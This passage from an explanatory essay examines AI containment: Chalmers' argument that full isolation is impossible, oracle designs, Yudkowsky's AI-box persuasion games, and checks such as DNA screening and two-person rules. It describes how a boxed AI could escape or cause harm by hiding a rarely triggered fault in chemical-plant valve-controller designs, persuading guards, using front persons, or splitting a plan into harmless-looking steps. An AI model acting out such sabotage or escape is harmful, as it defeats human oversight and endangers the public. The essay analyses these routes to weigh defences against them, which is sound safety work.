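In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter arrangement, in which the AI runs in a simulated world and people only watch. Even watching lets information out, because what people see affects what they do next. Chalmers concluded that a completely leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. People would also have to keep information from getting in, since an AI that had read human writing could learn how to influence people. Today's language models don't meet this condition, because they are trained on human writing.

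Chalmers thought a superintelligence in contact with people would get out if it wanted to. That claim goes well beyond the evidence on persuasion, and whether it is true depends on what those people are able to release. But he thought isolation was worth trying with early systems, and almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a similar idea, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

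These writers all use much the same reasoning. People isolate an AI instead of deleting it because they want something from it. They benefit only if they act on its output, and what they do then depends partly on what it wrote. Any useful output therefore gives the AI a way to affect the outside world.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that an isolated AI has some effect, not that it can choose the effect. How much it can choose depends on how many different answers people would accept. If somebody asks for the prime factors of a number and checks them, only one answer passes, and the AI can only give it or withhold it. A yes-or-no question whose answer nobody can check leaves the AI two options. Twenty of these questions allow about a million combinations of answers (2²⁰), and a long design allows far more. People could keep an AI's influence small by asking narrow questions with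 checkable answers, but many of the things they most want, such as a new medicine, aren't answers to questions of that kind.

### Designs that nobody can fully check

Suppose a company keeps an AI on an isolated computer and asks it to design electronic controllers for valves in chemical plants. An engineer types in the requirements and prints out the design. A factory makes the controllers, and plants around the world install them. The AI has communicated only with the engineer, and it hasn't had to persuade anyone, because the company wanted the design.

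The engineers test the design before they use it, but they can't test every possible sensor reading. If the controller reads 64 bits of sensor data at a time, there are 2⁶⁴ possible readings, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years. If the controller fails dangerously on just one reading, a trillion random tests would have about a one in 18 million chance of finding the fault. If the AI put the fault there on purpose, the people at the factory and the plants have unknowingly carried out its plan.

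Engineers have good defences against a faulty controller, whoever designed it. A plant can have a mechanical relief valve that opens at a certain pressure whatever the electronics do. The company could also require a mathematical proof that the controller never keeps a valve it controls closed above a safe pressure, and check the proof with a separate, trusted program. A valid proof doesn't depend on the AI's honesty. But it covers only the property that somebody thought to ask about, and it assumes that the sensors and the controlled valve behave as described. Nobody could write a similar proof for a new medicine, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of the human body.

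In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. This should work well for a question with one correct answer, but it would be hard to apply to the controller, since two honest designers would rarely produce the same circuit.

The AI in this example also faces serious difficulties, because it can't see whether the engineers changed its design, where the factory sent the controllers or what else is in the plants. If the fault has no effect, the AI may never find out why. An isolated AI could still plausibly cause a fatal accident this way, and perhaps mass casualties if many plants handled poisonous gas. A longer plan that needed adjusting along the way would be much harder to carry out through printed designs.

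Another defence is to build an AI that has no reason to plant a fault. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely various explanations and predictions are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Even honest predictions can change events; an election forecast, for instance, might influence how people vote. They suggest that the AI could make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it can't make a forecast come true by publishing it. A second check would withhold answers likely to do harm. If the proposal worked, it would make isolation less important, but it depends on training an AI that has no hidden aims.

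### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Yudkowsky began testing whether people could keep an AI isolated while talking to it. He played the AI in a private online chat, and a volunteer played the "gatekeeper", who alone could decide whether to release it. The volunteers had said they couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to persuade them to release it.

The conversation had to last at least two hours, and the gatekeeper had to keep taking part. Gatekeepers could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and could drop out of character. The AI won only if the gatekeeper chose to release it, so tricking someone into typing the words didn't count. Yudkowsky couldn't offer real bribes or make real threats, and had to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the AI stayed in. Both players could reveal only the result. Yudkowsky wrote down most of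 these rules after the second game, but he followed the ones for the AI in both games.

Yudkowsky won both games. People then offered to play him for thousands of dollars, and he won one more game, lost the next two and stopped. Another player, known as Tuxedage, reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013.

These results are very weak evidence about a real AI. Even if Yudkowsky's opponents had been a random sample, three wins in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The conversations are also secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he worried, reasonably, that sceptics would read a transcript and say they would have resisted.

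A gatekeeper also had little to lose. The gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game later wrote that they had tried not to care about the money and had wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. This gatekeeper doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. A real guard could lose their job or go to prison, though a real AI might also be able to offer the guard something of value.

Some rules favour the AI. If it claims to have a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper has to accept that the cure works, whereas a real laboratory could test it. The gatekeeper also can't consult a friend or hand the decision to a committee. Other rules make the AI's task harder. It doesn't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that the AI could use to escape, so the games leave out the danger in the controller example. A human player is also a poor substitute for a superintelligence that could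 talk to its guards for months.

In the games, some people who felt certain they would refuse changed their minds within hours, which is a good reason not to rely on one confident guard. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The controlled experiments on persuasion are better evidence of what AI systems can do, although none of their participants had been asked to guard anything.

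### What isolation still buys

Isolation greatly reduces the number of people an AI can reach. In an earlier example, one person in a thousand complied with a harmful request, so an AI that wrote to 5,000 people was more than 99% likely to find a helper. If it can talk only to five engineers, and each is no more likely to comply, the chance falls to about 0.5%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of isolation, because the engineers may talk to the AI every day for a year and have access to valuable equipment. But their employer can choose them carefully and replace anyone who seems too attached to the AI.

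An isolated AI can't pay anyone directly because it has no bank account. It also can't post a job, so it can't hire strangers for errands under a cover story. It could tell an engineer something worth money, but the engineer would have to take it out of the building and sell it. Threats are also harder, because the AI can't search for people's secrets or publish them. To blackmail one member of staff, it would probably need another to pass on the threat.

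The developers can also limit the length and speed of the AI's answers. This might make an isolated AI less persuasive, since AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters when researchers limited their messages in the same way. It would also make the AI less useful, especially to somebody who wants a long design.

Isolation also lets the developers keep a record of every message. Police investigating an AI on the open internet might have to search thousands of phones for its conversations, whereas in the locked room they are all in one log. An engineer who knows that colleagues read the log is less likely to help the AI secretly. The log won't necessarily reveal a hidden fault in a controller, because the dangerous design looks like any other. But if one controller causes an accident, the company can find and recall the others that came from the same AI.

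These benefits depend on people keeping the computer isolated. The computers that controlled Iran's centrifuges had no internet connection, yet Stuxnet reached them, probably on portable drives that people plugged in. Nobody had to persuade those people to attack the plant. An isolated AI also needs some way to receive data and updates, and people may take shortcuts when the approved way is slow.

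Isolation also makes an AI harder to sell. A company whose AI can only print answers will struggle against a rival whose AI can use the customer's email and run the customer's software. Vinge similarly argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell nevertheless recommended in *Human Compatible* (2019) that, if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, people should build an oracle with no internet access rather than a general-purpose agent.

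### Most AI systems are not isolated

The older arguments are about a single superhuman machine guarded by a few people. Today, more than a billion people use AI, and many models can search the web or use other software. Some also ask people to clear up ambiguities, as Zhu and Cai describe. Such questions are part of the product's intended use and aren't necessarily manipulative, but the older proposals tried to limit this kind of contact.

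Developers can still isolate a model during testing, and Anthropic did something similar when it suspended internet access in internal evaluations. But developers may then sell the same model with its connections restored. Isolation is even harder to enforce when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and connect it to whatever they like.

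In practice, containment now mostly means deciding which permissions to give an AI. An owner might let it read a calendar but not send invitations, or draft a payment that a person has to approve. According to Zhu and Cai, there is much stronger evidence that AI systems have gained new ways to act than that people can check the results and recover from mistakes. They suggest widening an AI's permissions only as far as there is good evidence that people can detect failures and recover from them. They also warn that having a button to take over from the AI doesn't prove that anyone has effective control.

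These limits help only if the AI's owner wants them and applies them well. A criminal who uses an AI to find accomplices will give it a bank account and a phone line. Society then has to rely on checks that work whether a person or an AI makes the request.

### Checks on people and equipment

A check at the physical stage of a plan can work without anyone knowing that an AI is involved. A laboratory supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether it comes from a terrorist, a deceived student or someone an AI is blackmailing. Different checks can block different ways of getting a person to act.

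| Check | What it can block | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | All five ways, if the order matches a known danger | Harmless-looking pieces, and suppliers that don't screen |
| Identity checks on hiring and payments | Mainly payment, and deception that depends on a false name | A real person who hires or pays on the AI's behalf |
| Two-person rules | Honest persuasion, payment or coercion that reaches only one of the two | A lie or a routine instruction that both accept |
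| Staff training | Mainly deception, and some coercion if victims know where to get help | Requests that look ordinary |

#### DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous germs and toxins, check whether the customer seems legitimate, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few points a biological design must pass through to get from a computer to the physical world. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening in the United States.

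Screening orders for synthetic DNA was voluntary in the United States until the government published a national policy on 5 November. Federally funded researchers who work with synthetic DNA will have to buy it, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, the requirements will take effect gradually over 340 days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to put the policy into practice, but the government hasn't given it enough extra money to do so.

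The new U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees, but a terrorist is unlikely to be one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close this gap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes the policy will also push suppliers to screen all their customers, which would extend the protection without a new law.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would go further by having the Secretary of Commerce write binding rules. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in January, and it went to a Senate committee. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an article in favour of the bill, says it would cover every supplier selling to American customers and require tests in which people try to get dangerous orders through.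 Fines could reach $750,000 for a company, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

American rules can't reach every supplier. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and ChinaTalk warns that customers could order from less strict countries. Even if 99% of suppliers screened their orders, a determined buyer would look for the other 1%, and an AI could do much of the searching. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

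Screening also misses some ways of obtaining a dangerous germ. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier. The new policy covers only newly sold desktop machines, so the many already in laboratories remain a risk. Gronvall supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help against an epidemic from any source.

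#### Identity checks

Banks in most countries have to check who their customers are. An AI has no passport, so it would need to steal an account, use a poorly regulated cryptocurrency service or find a person to open an account for it. Hiring websites such as RentAHuman could also check the identities of people who post jobs.

Identity checks do little against an AI that persuades someone to act for free, and nothing against a warehouse system whose owner is already a legitimate employer. They also fail if one helper is willing to lend a name. Christina Chapman, an American living in Arizona, helped North Korean workers who couldn't have passed an honest check to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies under stolen identities. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the country.

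That case involved false workers rather than a false employer, but an AI could use a front person in much the same way. The check would still have some value, because the front person might refuse or tell someone, and the police would have a real name to investigate.

#### Two-person rules

Some organisations don't let anyone use dangerous equipment alone. For example, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time to launch an American Minuteman nuclear missile, and one person can't reach both switches. An AI that persuaded only one of them couldn't get the missile launched.

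If an AI had a 5% chance of winning over each of two officers, and the chances were independent, it would have a 0.25% chance of winning over both. But the chances may not be independent. Suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a lie that would fool both officers at once, such as a convincing false order. The chance of winning over both is then about 2.1%, more than eight times as high. A two-person rule works best when the two people get their information from different places and either can refuse without being punished. If both follow the same scheduling software, the second person adds little protection.

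Yudkowsky listed possible versions of the AI-box game in which the AI had to persuade a committee, but left it to others to try them. It would be useful to know how much harder a second gatekeeper makes the AI's task, though role-plays would be a poor way to find out.

Airlines have tried a version of the rule. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. European regulators then recommended that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant usually came in when a pilot left. The regulators relaxed the advice the next year, and German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, saying it hadn't made flights safer. A flight attendant might not recognise a dangerous setting or be able to overpower a pilot. The second person has to understand the work well enough to notice a problem and be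 able to stop it.

#### Staff training

Training is mainly a defence against deception. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong received a message asking for a secret payment and suspected fraud. A video call with computer-generated imitations of senior colleagues removed the doubt, and the employee sent about $25 million to the fraudsters.

Being suspicious wasn't enough in this case, because the employee checked the request through a channel the fraudsters controlled. Training would help more if it gave staff a fixed procedure, such as calling the manager back on a number they already had. A bank could also refuse a large transfer until somebody had made that call.

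General warnings seem to achieve little. Researchers at the University of California San Diego and elsewhere sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months to see who would click on them. The failure rates of trained and untrained staff differed by less than two percentage points. Most people spent very little time on the training material, so better training might do more. But an organisation that wants to protect a dangerous machine shouldn't assume that a yearly course will be enough.

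#### When every step looks harmless

All these checks are weaker when an AI divides its plan into innocent-looking tasks. A DNA supplier may see only one piece of a dangerous sequence, and a bank may see only a small payment to a reputable courier. Two technicians may both approve a repair that looks routine, and people aren't trained to report a request to collect a parcel.

One answer is to let somebody see the pieces together. Esvelt warns that a customer could split a dangerous DNA order among several companies, and the Cotton bill would require suppliers to support a way of detecting split orders without revealing customers' private data. This is feasible because a computer can compare the DNA sequences. Connecting a chemical order, a rented garage and a van booking would be much harder, since the companies hold different kinds of records and have no reason to share them.

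Collecting all those records in one place would also expose millions of people to surveillance and produce many false alarms. If a system examined ten million customers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, investigators would have 10,000 innocent people to look into. They might miss a real plan among so many false alarms, or start to ignore the alarms.

It is often more practical to put the strictest checks where the parts of an attack have to come together. However many couriers carry the parts, somebody eventually has to handle the finished germ or operate the dam's gates, and an organisation can guard a laboratory or a control room far more easily than a whole economy. Some attacks have no such point. An arsonist needs only petrol and a lighter, which shops can't sensibly refuse to sell.
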